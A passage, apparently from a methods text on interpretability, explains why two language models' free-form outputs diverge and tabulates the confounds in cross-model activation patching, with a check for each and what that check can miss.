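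When two models write freely, their texts also soon diverge. If they choose different tokens 2% of the time, about 64% of their answers will differ within 50 tokens. Once the answers differ, the models' internal states differ partly because they are processing different words. Lee and colleagues avoided this by giving both models identical tokens throughout.

The table pairs each problem with a check. Most of the checks can miss something.

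| Problem | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The code copies the wrong values | Copy a model's state into itself, which should change nothing | Positions or layers that the patch leaves out |
| Almost any foreign state would have the same effect | Copy a state from an unrelated prompt, or make a random change of the same size | A wrong route that only the right state activates |
| The receiving model never produces such a state | Keep later neurons within their normal ranges | Unusual combinations of normal values |
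| The two models use different internal coordinates | Estimate a rotation on other prompts, apply it without rescaling and repeat the test, as in *Same Targets, Different Computation* | Differences that one rotation can't describe |
| A partial copy opens a dormant route | Compare its effect with that of the whole state | A dormant route with the same effect as the whole state, as in the tiny network |
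| Later layers compensate | Apply the change in fractions, and repeat with later components frozen | Which component compensates, if only the total is measured |
| A learned dictionary creates the difference | Use control prompts and dictionaries of several sizes | Errors that all the dictionaries share |
| Many places would work equally well | Optimize edits at random places just as thoroughly | Good places outside the random sample |
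| The result depends on the measure | Repeat with the logit difference and a second measure of behavior | Effects that neither measure covers |
| The models write different texts | Give both the same tokens, then score complete answers separately | How early differences build up, if only the first test is run |
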